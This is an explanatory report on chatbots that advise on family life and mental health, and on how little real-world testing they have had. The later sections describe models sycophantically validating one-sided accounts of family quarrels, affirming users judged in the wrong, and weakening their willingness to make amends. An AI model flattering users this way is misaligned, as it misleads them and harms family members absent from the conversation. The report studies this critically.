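# AI advice on family life and mental health: the risks of use without real-world validation

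## What are these tools, and what counts as testing them?

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. People now ask these systems questions they would once have taken to a relative, a doctor, a therapist or a search engine, such as how to handle a toddler's tantrums, whether to leave a partner, or what to do about panic attacks. Researchers have tested most of the systems on written situations, but few on people who needed help and used the tool for months. Researchers do not yet know whether good results in written tests carry over to real families and patients, which matters because the tools are already widely used for this kind of advice.

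People bring these requests to two kinds of product. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are assistants for almost any task. Their makers did not build them for therapy or family support, but people use them for both. Hundreds of millions of people regularly use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Harvard Medicine, the magazine of Harvard Medical School. Developers design purpose-built tools for mental-health or family support. One example is Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College that exists only as a research prototype.

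The requests concern family life or mental health. A father might write that his 13-year-old has barely spoken to him since the divorce, and ask whether he should read her messages. A student might write that she has hardly slept for two weeks and sees no point in getting up, and ask whether she is depressed. The two areas overlap, since the father may be struggling himself, but mental health advice is easier to check. Psychiatry has standard questionnaires for symptoms, so a researcher can measure whether the student improves. A good outcome for the father and daughter is harder to measure, and the chatbot has only the father's account.

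Chatbots for distress are much older than language models. Some sixty years ago, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a message and turned them into questions, so a remark about one's mother produced an invitation to say more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that users found it comforting, which surprised Weizenbaum. Later products such as Woebot and Wysa were also rule-based, with replies that developers wrote in advance or confined to a fixed treatment plan. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes a shift away from that design. The Woebot app closed in 2025, and Wysa now combines scripted rules with generated text. The shift matters a great deal for testing because a clinician can read every line of a script before release, but a language model composes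 each reply afresh, so nobody can read them all beforehand.

### How many people ask

Two polls from early 2026 cover American adults. One is by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, and the other appears in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks the results down by age. Two other surveys cover younger people. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of American teenagers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a study by the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gallup surveyed 15,925 people online between May 28 and August 21, 2026, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). The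 surveys did not all ask the same questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | US adults | Information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool, past year | 16% (ages 18–29: 28%) |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% (ages 18–29: 20%) |
| Pew, in Silberling | US teenagers | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
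| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Asking AI for advice | 68% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The two adult polls had similar results, despite their different headline figures. KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up the symptoms of a mental illness. When KFF asked what they had used the tools for, 9% of all adults said they had talked through personal concerns as if with a companion, and 11% said they had wanted advice or coping skills. Both figures are close to Pew's 10%. So roughly one American adult in ten uses a chatbot for something like support, and a somewhat larger group consults one about mental health.

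As Gault reports it, the Gallup question behind the 68% figure did not specify a subject, so it could count advice about homework or a used car as well as advice about despair. The 33% figure for using AI as a companion is more relevant, though companionship need not involve asking for help. Respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but the researchers stress that a survey cannot show which led to which. American polls may also be a poor guide to other countries, since only 20% of the young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

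Some published estimates are far higher. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives a range of roughly 25% to 50%, based on general-population surveys in Germany and Britain and samples of Americans who already used chatbots. Sampling only existing users raises the share because it excludes people who never use chatbots.

Use also varies within the United States. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. The shares were 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among White adults. Age explains some of this, since younger adults are the heaviest users and the most likely to lack insurance.

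There is no comparable figure for family advice. Pew's chart of uses, which range from information searches to companionship, has no item for parenting or relationships, and KFF asked about health. A mother who asks ChatGPT how to talk to her son about drinking may be counted under emotional support, under advice, or not at all.

### Why they ask

KFF asked everyone who had used AI for physical or mental health why they did so, so the answers are only a rough guide to why people use it when they are distressed. The most common major reason, named by 65%, was getting quick or immediate information, while 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among those aged 50 and over. Among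 users with incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost.

Some people turn to chatbots for health information because they want privacy from other people. In the KFF poll, 36% of users gave as a major reason that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 35% of those asked said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Privacy from the company that runs the chatbot is a separate concern. KFF found that 77% of the public worried about the privacy of medical information people give to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records.

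A shortage of care underlies the individual motives. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026), an essay on the evidence for these chatbots, cites World Health Organization figures from September 2025 showing that more than a billion people live with a mental-health condition and that the median country has 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) adds stigma and geography to the barriers that a cheap, always-available chatbot might lower.

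Long waits for care are a weaker argument for AI tools in some places than proponents suppose. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, typically starts treatment 21 days after referral and meets both of its national waiting standards. SmarterArticles notes that the serious delays are in children's services and in care for severe, lasting illness. Delays in these services are particularly hard on families.

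For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a long wait for help or no help at all. This is a good reason to want such tools, but it is not evidence that they work. It also makes errors more serious. In the KFF poll, only 42% of the people who had asked AI about their mental health later followed up with a mental-health professional, so the rest had no professional to catch a bad answer.

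### The ladder of testing

Developers often describe these tools as tested, but the word can mean very different things. In *World Psychiatry* in 2025, Yining Hua, Steve Siddals, John Torous and colleagues reviewed 160 studies of mental-health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. According to SmarterArticles, they sorted the studies into three levels: technical tests, feasibility pilots and trials of clinical efficacy.

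**Technical tests** check whether the software does what its makers intend. The most common kind is the scenario-based test, in which a system responds to written or generated situations and no real person is seeking help. In a test on general medicine published in February 2026, Rachel Draelos and colleagues wrote 222 questions in the style of real patients, collected answers from four chatbots, and had 16 physicians grade all 888 answers. The physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. Such a test can expose a dangerous reply before anyone acts on it, but it cannot show what a patient would do after reading the reply.

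Accuracy at detecting illness is a technical result too. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, reports that language models correctly flagged 84% to 93% of people with depression or anxiety and correctly cleared 80% to 96% of people without. Those rates are respectable for a screening questionnaire, but a tool could match them without making any of its users feel better.

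A single question and answer doesn't represent an hour-long conversation well. To test longer exchanges without recruiting people, developers use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person seeking help. The instructions might describe a new mother who complains of tiredness in her first message and mentions thoughts of self-harm only in her sixth. The tool and the simulated user exchange messages for a set number of turns. An automated judge, which is another language model, then scores the tool's replies against written criteria. One criterion might be whether the tool made a crisis referral, meaning a reply that directs a person at risk to a helpline, an emergency service or other human help.

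Testing with simulated users is fast and cheap, and it lets a team test emergencies that it could not ethically stage with volunteers. But a simulated user exists only in the chat, so it cannot try the advice on a real baby, argue with a husband about it, or delete the app after a week. The scores are also only as good as the judge, so careful teams compare a sample of its verdicts with those of clinicians.

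**Feasibility pilots** test whether real people will use the tool, keep using it and find it acceptable. They tend to be small. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reviewed 27 studies of several designs, published between 2023 and 2025. Fifteen had fewer than 50 participants, 18 had no control group, and 22 recruited whoever was easiest to reach. The lack of control groups is the most serious of these problems. People often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later with no help at all. Without a control group, a pilot cannot separate that natural recovery from an effect of the chatbot.

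**Efficacy trials** test whether a tool improves symptoms. Researchers randomly assign people to the tool or a comparison group, then measure both groups on the same clinical scale. In the Therabot trial, published in March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues assigned 210 adults to either four weeks with the chatbot or a waitlist, a comparison group that gets no treatment until the trial ends. The Therabot group improved more, but a waitlist is a weak comparison because it does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of attention and hope.

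### What the 16% figure means

Hua and colleagues found that 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots tested clinical efficacy, while 77% were still in early validation. Across all 160 studies, including those of older rule-based systems, 47% tested efficacy. Because that 47% includes the language-model studies, the share for the older systems alone is higher.

Some of the gap exists because language models are newer. Rule-based systems dominated the research until 2023, and trials take years to plan, run and publish, so a review that stopped at 2024 could cover only early research on language models. It does not include Therabot's trial. But other evidence points the same way. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a separate review of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, found 37 on technical feasibility and four on treatment-related outcomes. Only two of those four included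 patients with a diagnosis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* judges the evidence for purpose-built chatbots to be growing but limited, and stronger for the older kind. A company that replaces its scripts with a language model cannot simply rely on its old trial results, because its users no longer get the replies that helped people in those trials.

The review's 16% is a share of studies, not products, but it is often misquoted. Suhas BN, Andrew Sherrill and colleagues open an April 2026 preprint by stating that only 16% of language-model chatbot *interventions* have undergone rigorous efficacy testing, which is easily misread as meaning that 16% of products have passed a trial. If 16 of 100 published studies were efficacy trials, and all 16 tested the same two chatbots, the figure would still be 16%, however many hundreds of other chatbots were on sale.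 An app that nobody has studied isn't counted. SmarterArticles concludes that the true share among the tools people actually use is almost certainly lower, which seems right, given that most commercial apps never appear in an academic journal. The figure also counts efficacy trials whether or not they found a benefit, so it is not a success rate.

### Evidence from real use

The three rungs leave out deployment audits, which are systematic checks of conversations that real users have had with a released system. Auditors sample these conversations, remove identifying details, and have clinicians or an automated judge look for events such as a missed sign of suicidal thinking or a reply that flatters a user's mistaken belief. Because the sample comes from ordinary use, an audit can estimate how often something goes wrong, which invented scenarios cannot do. Such estimates are needed. When Alexander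 Diel and colleagues catalogued 22 types of mental-health harm from 119 papers in August 2026, they still could not say how often some of the best-known chatbot faults occur or how they affect users.

Audits also have limits. The company holds the conversations, so outsiders usually depend on its cooperation. The record also ends when the user closes the window. A man who writes that he feels calmer may be calmer, or he may have wanted to end the conversation. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether he would have done as well by phoning his sister.

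Real-world validation means evidence from the people a tool is for, in their ordinary lives, over the time they would use it. Tests with simulated users meet none of those conditions. The Therabot trial met the first, since its participants had real symptoms, but clinicians monitored them and could step in, and the trial lasted four weeks. An audit shows how people use a tool in ordinary life but rarely what happened to them afterwards. Convincing evidence would require following real users long enough to see both what the tool told them and how they fared. For a parenting tool, that might mean a school year, and the study would need to follow the child too.

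## How has a family-advice system been tested without any families?

Some family-advice tools have been evaluated from start to finish without any parents or children taking part. *Role-Playing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Support Framework for Detecting and Addressing Family Communication Bias* (Harada, Kimura and Inoshita, 2025) reports one such evaluation, from Japan. The system takes a written conversation between a parent and a child, looks for signs that the child is hiding a feeling, and writes advice for both of them. The paper describes its methods openly, so a reader can follow the whole test.

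The system looks for what the authors call "ideal parent bias" and for "suppressed emotion". The first means expectations that parents hold without noticing, for example that a child must get top marks or that boys shouldn't cry. The second is the anxiety or frustration that a child feels in response but cannot say aloud. The authors argue that such pressure usually comes from goodwill, so outsiders rarely notice it or step in.

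### Models wrote the families

The test material is 30 conversations in Japanese. For each one, the authors specified a child's age and personality, and a parent's gender, upbringing and expectations. In one conversation, a father from a "sports-elite" family, who thinks unathletic people are inferior, talks to his shy nine-year-old.

Language models then wrote the conversations. One wrote the parent's lines, following instructions that set the type and strength of the expectation. Another wrote the child's lines, in which the child complied, resisted or fell silent depending on how much emotion the child was supposed to be holding back. A third narrated and added psychological notes. Each conversation had ten turns and moved from an introduction through a conflict to a resolution.

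Specialists in parent-child communication edited the conversations. They gave the more biased parents extra commands and negations, and gave the children short phrases with age-appropriate vocabulary. The editing probably made the conversations more lifelike, but it may also have made them easier to classify, because parents with strong expectations now showed them in their wording. A real father can put the same pressure on a child without saying anything, for example by going quiet when she mentions that she has dropped football.

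### From transcript to advice

The authors divided most of the work among "agents", each of which is the same language model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, under different instructions.

Three agents analyze the conversation. The first is instructed to act as a psychological counselor. It rates the strength of the suppression from 1 to 5 and assigns it to one of six types (anxiety, emotional, fear, social, behavioral or self-esteem), with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The second estimates the child's age, gender and family background. The third describes the parent's expectation in ordinary language. Its instructions list six examples, including academic excellence, gender norms and comparison with siblings, but it may describe a mixture. Another agent combines these outputs into two reports, one on the child and one on the parent.

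The software then picks a panel of five from 50 role-played experts. Forty come from eight professional fields, such as psychology, education and social work, with five in each. The other ten represent outlooks such as those of parents with lived experience, fathers who are caregivers, and philosophers. A separate language model, BERT, converts each expert's written background and the reports into lists of 768 numbers that represent their meaning, and the software measures how similar the lists are. The three experts whose backgrounds most closely match the reports join the panel. GPT-4o-mini then adds two from the lower half of the ranking so that the panel includes some disagreement.

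The discussion has four steps:

1. Each expert reads the conversation and the reports and drafts some advice.
2. Each expert comments on the other four drafts, which makes 20 comments in all.
3. Each expert revises its draft in light of the four comments it received.
4. A final agent merges the five revisions into feedback, with one version for the child and one for the parent.

The psychologist, the social worker and the philosopher are all GPT-4o-mini, so they are likely to share its blind spots. In a case conference at a family clinic, five people who trained separately and have known different families can correct one another in ways that five sets of instructions may not. The paper doesn't compare the panel's advice with the model's answer to a single request, so readers can't tell whether the discussion improved the advice.

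### What 43% accuracy means

Three people in their twenties, none with specialized training in psychology, judged the results. The authors reasonably wanted intuitive human reactions, but all three judges came from Almondays, the same company as the three authors.

The system's label for the child's suppressed emotion matched the raters' majority vote in 13 of the 30 conversations, or 43.3%. Picking one of the six types at random would match about 17% of the time, so the system did better than chance. How much better is hard to say from 30 cases. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion from a small sample, gives the 95% interval as

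(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 13/30, n = 30 and z = 1.96, this comes to 0.441 ± 0.167, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 27% to 61%. This range accounts only for chance variation among conversations generated in the same way. It does not account for the difference between generated conversations and real ones, which could be much larger.

The system's accuracy also varied across the six types. It correctly labeled five of the six conversations in which the raters saw suppressed anxiety, but only eight of the other 24. It often confused behavioral suppression with emotional or self-esteem suppression. The paper also reports a precision of 62%, but that is an average across the six types, not the share of correct answers. Estimates of the child's age were off by two years on average. The authors consider this a strong result, but for a nine-year-old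 it could mean advice suited to a child of seven or eleven.

The system's stated confidence stayed near 0.85 throughout. If that figure were accurate, about 25 of the 30 labels would have been right, but the actual hit rate was about half that. Harada and colleagues point out the mismatch and warn that it could lead users to trust the output too much. A parent who reads, with 85% confidence, that her son is suppressing fear has no way of knowing that the labels are much less accurate than stated.

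Another problem with the answer key is that it comes from a majority vote of three adults on what a fictional child was feeling. When the system disagreed with the raters, its reading may sometimes have been more sensible. In a real family, a researcher could at least ask the child or watch how she behaved afterwards.

The raters liked the advice far more than one would expect from the accuracy figure. On five-point scales, they gave the child's version high marks for empathy, safety and clarity, and one rater gave it perfect scores in nearly every category. Another gave slightly lower marks for whether a child could act on it. The parent's version also scored well overall, although one rater consistently marked it down, especially for clarity. With only three raters, one person's taste can change the overall result.

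By the raters' judgment, the system misnamed the child's feeling in 17 of 30 conversations, yet they still thought the advice was good. Perhaps naming the exact feeling matters little, because patient listening suits most unhappy children. Or perhaps the raters were mainly responding to tone.

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Can AI Be a Good Assistant in Parent-Child Communication?*, asked 103 American college students to rate two replies to a teenager who wants a miniskirt that her parents think is too short. ChatGPT wrote one reply, and a focus group of professors and students wrote the other. The raters scored ChatGPT's reply as more supportive (6.19 against 5.48) but the human reply as more honest (6.29 against 5.83) and more competent (5.91 against 5.57). The human reply told the girl to wear long biker shorts underneath, while ChatGPT's suggested finding "a balance". One reply from each side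 is too little to judge ChatGPT in general, and no teenager or parent tried either suggestion. But the results do suggest that a test that mostly rewards warmth will favor the kind of text that language models write easily.

### Models also played the families getting better

Harada and colleagues then tried to find out whether the advice would change how a parent and child talk. They gave the system the original conversation and both pieces of advice, and had it write the next conversation. The same three people rated these follow-ups on eight criteria, four about the child and four about the parent. Two raters gave average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for the child's emotional release, the parent's empathic tone and the parent's awareness of the bias. The third gave lower scores, but all three gave at least 4.0 for constructive dialogue. The researchers treated the follow-up conversations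 as "proxies for behavioral change".

This reasoning is circular because language models wrote the families, gave them advice and then played the families improving. A model that has the advice in its instructions will tend to write a parent who follows it, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The simulated father reads all the advice, understands it and apologizes, whereas a real father might skim it, resent it, or follow it until the next bad school report. The high scores show that GPT-4o-mini can write a convincing reconciliation when its instructions describe how one should go.

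Another weakness of the design is that the original conversations already ended in a resolution, so the follow-ups might well have been warm without any advice. The paper doesn't report a comparison that would test this. The researchers could easily have generated a second set of follow-ups with no advice, or with advice meant for a different family, and mixed them in without telling the raters. If those had scored just as well, the advice would have made no difference even inside the simulation.

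The study shows only that a small language model can produce plausible, kind-sounding feedback about an invented family quarrel, and that three lay readers mostly approved of it. It contains no evidence that any parent spoke differently or that any child became more willing to talk. The paper's abstract describes potential for "positive transformation in family interactions", but its conclusion is more careful. There, the paper reports that nobody has yet evaluated the system "in real family settings or over long-term use", and attributes this to the inherent difficulty of such testing.

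### Sixteen families in a laboratory

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025) did involve families. In *PACEE*, they built an assistant for parents of children aged three to six. Children of that age often can't explain what they feel, so the tool supports the parent, who does most of the talking. It suggests what to say, generates pictures of the situation, reports afterwards on how the parent did, and builds a profile of the child's emotions. Before building it, the team interviewed five kindergarten teachers and five parents and watched five families talk through a difficult emotion.

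They then invited 16 parent-child pairs in China to a two-hour laboratory session. Each pair had two conversations, one about not coming first and one about performing on stage. They used PACEE for one and Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, for the other. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which topic. Parents could see the same five-stage guide to emotional conversations in both conditions. The Japanese study lacked this kind of comparison.

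| Average per conversation | With PACEE | With Doubao |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Speaking turns | 60 | 38 |
| Parent's words | 1,597 | 994 |
| Child's words | 370 | 165 |
| Parent's emotion words | 111 | 70 |
| Child's emotion words | 19 | 10 |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant. Parents also reported more satisfaction, less effort and less frustration when using PACEE. The authors conclude that the tool encouraged richer emotional exchanges, but the averages suggest that families used more emotion words simply because they talked for longer. Emotion words made up about 7% of the parents' words in both conditions, and about 5% of the children's words with PACEE and 6% with Doubao. Longer conversations may still be worthwhile, especially with a four-year-old who usually answers in one word.

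The session was also too short to show whether the effect would last. To check for a novelty effect, Mei and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each PACEE conversation and found no drop in participation. That rules out boredom within a quarter of an hour, but not by a family's third week with the app. Parents' confidence in their parenting did not change significantly, and the authors suggest that this would take a longer intervention.

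Real parents also raised doubts that a simulated parent is unlikely to volunteer. Two of the 16 questioned whether the software could read subtle emotions or notice when a child was lying. Some worried that borrowed phrases would weaken their own way of talking to their children, and one wanted the tool to avoid subjects that were taboo in the family. Another parent had assumed that their son was nervous about going on stage, until the tool suggested that he missed his mother's support. The study had no way to find out whether the tool was right. Mei and colleagues say they don't claim that PACEE makes parents better at emotional coaching, and they call for long studies in homes.

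### What studies of family tools have measured

PACEE's short session is typical of its field. In *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies of language models in family education, which they define broadly to include parents' own learning. They searched 19 human-computer interaction research outlets up to May 2026. Most of the studies concern reading, language, knowledge of AI or family relationships.

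All 53 studies used human participants or records of their interactions, and 44 centered on children and their parents. Some of those 44 only interviewed parents about what they would want, so fewer than 44 had families try a tool. The review gives no total for families who used a working system, but its list of studies allows a rough count. Seventeen entries report only design requirements, people's opinions, or the results of using a model to analyze records. That leaves at most 36 studies that could show what happened when a family used a tool.

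The review does not tabulate how long the studies lasted either. It describes several that each took place in a single session, and one ten-day field trial in which refugee families used a tool called Culture Link to tell stories about home. Culture Link generates images, and the reviewers caution that the study doesn't by itself show what a language model contributed. They conclude that "short deployments" limit the evidence as a whole.

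In one encouraging result, minimally verbal autistic children and their parents conversed more often and took turns more smoothly when using a tool called AACessTalk. Other studies measured vocabulary, spatial language during block play, or engagement with a story. But Luo and colleagues warn that not all the reported outcomes are gains in learning. For example, the work on ARCH, a pediatric chatbot, gathered design requirements from families and an appraisal from experts but did not demonstrate that the chatbot improved communication.

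One result that bears directly on PACEE comes from families who read stories with a tool called CharacterCritique. Parents and children had fewer rounds of dialogue than in ordinary reading but covered more topics, so a researcher who counted only one of these could judge the tool a failure or a success depending on which it was. The reviewers conclude that the amount of conversation cannot by itself show whether a parent's involvement did any good.

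The 53 studies are also skewed toward tools that were tested with families. A study qualified only if a family relationship shaped who took part or how they interacted, which would rule out tests like the Japanese one, where the only people involved were editors and raters. We therefore can't use the review to estimate what share of family tools have been tested with families.

### The case for starting without families

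Testing on invented families first is often the responsible choice. If an untried program tells a frightened child to confront a violent parent, no real child is hurt, and no real family's privacy is at risk. The Japanese test exposed two faults, the confusion between types of emotion and the inflated confidence, before any parent could rely on the system.

Yirmiya, Refoua and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and acceptability of the MentiParent AI chatbot*, make the case for testing in stages. Their tool lets a parent rehearse a hard conversation with a simulated child while a simulated therapist comments. Sixty mental-health practitioners and trainees first tried a version with an estranged 14-year-old, and then 36 parents tried one about a girl who vapes at school. The practitioners gave the tool an average of 5.6 out of 7 on whether it could form part of an intervention for parents,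 and the parents gave it 6.0. Each person used it once, and the researchers did not measure what happened at home. But they present the ratings as a step before a test of effectiveness, and they plan to measure parents' skills before and after use. Simulating a child is also more defensible here, because a real person practices with it and the researchers don't count the simulated child's improvement as a finding.

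*Initial testing of the College Parent Guide* takes a similar position on a chatbot that helps parents talk to students about drinking. Experts judged its advice accurate and generally beneficial, but the paper still calls for evaluation with parents before anyone puts it into use. Zhang, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being*, did give their chatbot to parents of autistic children, though without a control group.

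The defense that a tool is an early prototype can justify continuing to develop it, but not claiming that it helps families. Harada and colleagues could also have taken low-risk intermediate steps. The review includes studies in which researchers used language models to analyze records of real homework sessions and real play between adults and children. Testing the detecting agents on recordings like these would have shown whether they could handle real family talk, and nobody would have been given advice. Parents or family counselors could have replaced the three colleagues as raters. Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026), in *Words are not enough*, got a substantial critique of ChatGPT's emotional support from only 17 caregivers and mental-health professionals, who wanted a chatbot that listened actively and took account of culture, religion and language.

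### Why homes are hard to study

Testing in homes is much harder. A system like the Japanese one needs a transcript, so someone has to record a family argument, and everyone in the room, including the child, has to agree to that. Families with the most to hide may refuse. A parent may also see private remarks that the child made about them. Luo and colleagues found little evidence on how families settle disagreements over what parents may see.

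Still, one team has tested a parenting chatbot in homes. Fink, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*, enrolled 2,461 mothers and babies in a mostly rural part of the Andes and randomly assigned whole communities to a chatbot, to home visits every two weeks, or to no extra support. The babies were three to nine months old when they joined, and the researchers tested their development at about two and a half years. Children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than the control group (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), a gain that would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Home visits produced a gain of 0.17 standard deviations but cost roughly 15 times as much as the chatbot.

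This is the strongest evidence of benefit for any family tool discussed here, but it doesn't apply directly to chatbots that write their own advice, because the Peruvian chatbot selected activities that human experts had written. The trial also found no significant change in the mothers' mental health or in the emotional support that observers saw them give their children, which is closer to what the Japanese system and PACEE are meant to improve.

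The trial also shows how hard such evidence is to gather. Staff could not connect 166 of the 1,174 families in the chatbot group, often because there was no phone available, and these families were poorer and less educated than the rest. About 11% of all the families did not complete the final survey. Parents inevitably knew which kind of help they were getting. Even a simple trial that assigned families individually would need about 1,300 in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.11 standard deviations, while PACEE's evaluation had 16 in total.

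The time a trial takes may be the hardest obstacle for developers of language models. Fink and colleagues began enrolling families in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and published their results in March 2026. Their chatbot's content and main functions stayed stable throughout. A company that replaces its underlying model every few months would no longer offer the tested product by the end of a trial that long.

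## What can go wrong when an AI advises one member of a family?

Harada and colleagues gave their system both sides of a family conversation, and the parents and children who tried PACEE sat in the same room. People who ask a general-purpose chatbot about a family quarrel usually give it only their own account. The chatbot can't contact the other relatives for theirs, and unless it asks questions, it has only the details the user thought worth mentioning.

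Advice about insomnia has the same limit, but the person who asks is the one who lives with the result, whereas family advice also affects people who never saw the question. If a woman stops inviting her mother for the holidays because a chatbot encouraged it, the mother loses those visits without giving her side of the story. Family members also often have unequal power. For example, a parent can take away a teenager's phone. A violent man and his frightened wife may both complain that their spouse doesn't respect them, and the same sympathetic reply could comfort her and embolden him.

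### One quarrel, two accounts

In an invented case, Leah is 16 and has to be home by ten on a Saturday. She gets in at midnight, and her phone has been off all evening. Her father shouts, takes the phone and tells her she will get it back in a month.

That night, Leah's father types his account to an AI. He says his daughter was two hours late and unreachable, and he had started ringing hospitals. When he punished her, she called him a control freak. He asks whether he was too harsh. A validating reply would tell him that his fear was understandable, that teenagers need clear limits, and that he should hold firm. The next day, Leah types her own account on a school laptop. She says her phone had died, and she had stayed with a friend who was drunk and being sick. Her dad wouldn't let her explain. A validating reply would praise her loyalty, call the punishment excessive and tell her that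 she deserves to be heard.

Everything in both accounts and both replies could be true, but the father left out that he had cut Leah off, and Leah left out that she could have borrowed a phone. Each of them now has what looks like an outside opinion in their favor. He has less reason to ask where she was, she has less reason to tell him, and he may take her silence to mean she is hiding something. The chatbot would have served them better by asking him whether he knew why she was late, or asking her what he might have been imagining at half past eleven. Each would then have had something to find out from the other.

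Khawaja (2026) argues in the commentary *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* that the speed and structure of AI advice often reinforce one narrative of a conflict. Some experimental evidence supports this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models given opposing versions of a dispute affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases. The disputes came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong.

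Their own experiment used 2,939 posts from the same forum. They had one model rewrite each post without changing the underlying conflict, then asked four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was to blame. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range of inconsistency the models show when they answer the same question twice. Changing the point of view, such as by retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable when nobody was to blame, which may be the case in many family quarrels.

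However, when the researchers added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models often blamed the narrator more.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it. It is fairly easy to spot when a model agrees with a user who gets the capital of France wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a form that is harder to check in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can even contradict the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

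Training on people's approval is one likely cause. In a common method, a company shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second model to give each reply a score, r, that predicts those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores. Suppose two replies are equally useful, but reply A takes the user's side and people choose it 60% of the time. To fit those choices, A's score must be higher than the other reply's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The training now rewards flattery, although nobody asked for it. The person who preferred the reply to Leah's father made that choice without hearing from Leah.

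Cheng's team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, on 2,000 forum posts in which readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases, while the human figure was zero because the researchers chose the posts that way. On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. That comparison excludes replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action, which left only 885 of the 3,027 replies for the median model. The result is therefore better evidence of which way models lean when they take a clear position than of how often they flatter ordinary users.

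### What agreement does to an apology

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where forum readers had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things.

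| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are differences in points between people who got sycophantic advice and people who got non-sycophantic advice. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a paragraph they have just read. Half a point is still a noticeable loss from one short chat. In messages they wrote to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice, possibly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person.

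Participants rated the sycophantic advice as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. They often called it "objective" or "fair". Neither a warm tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. So users cannot rely on how advice feels to tell whether it is flattering them, and a notice that the adviser is an AI probably won't protect them.

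These are intentions, which the researchers measured straight after the conversation. Nobody contacted the other person in the conflict or checked whether an apology followed. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng and colleagues say they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress.

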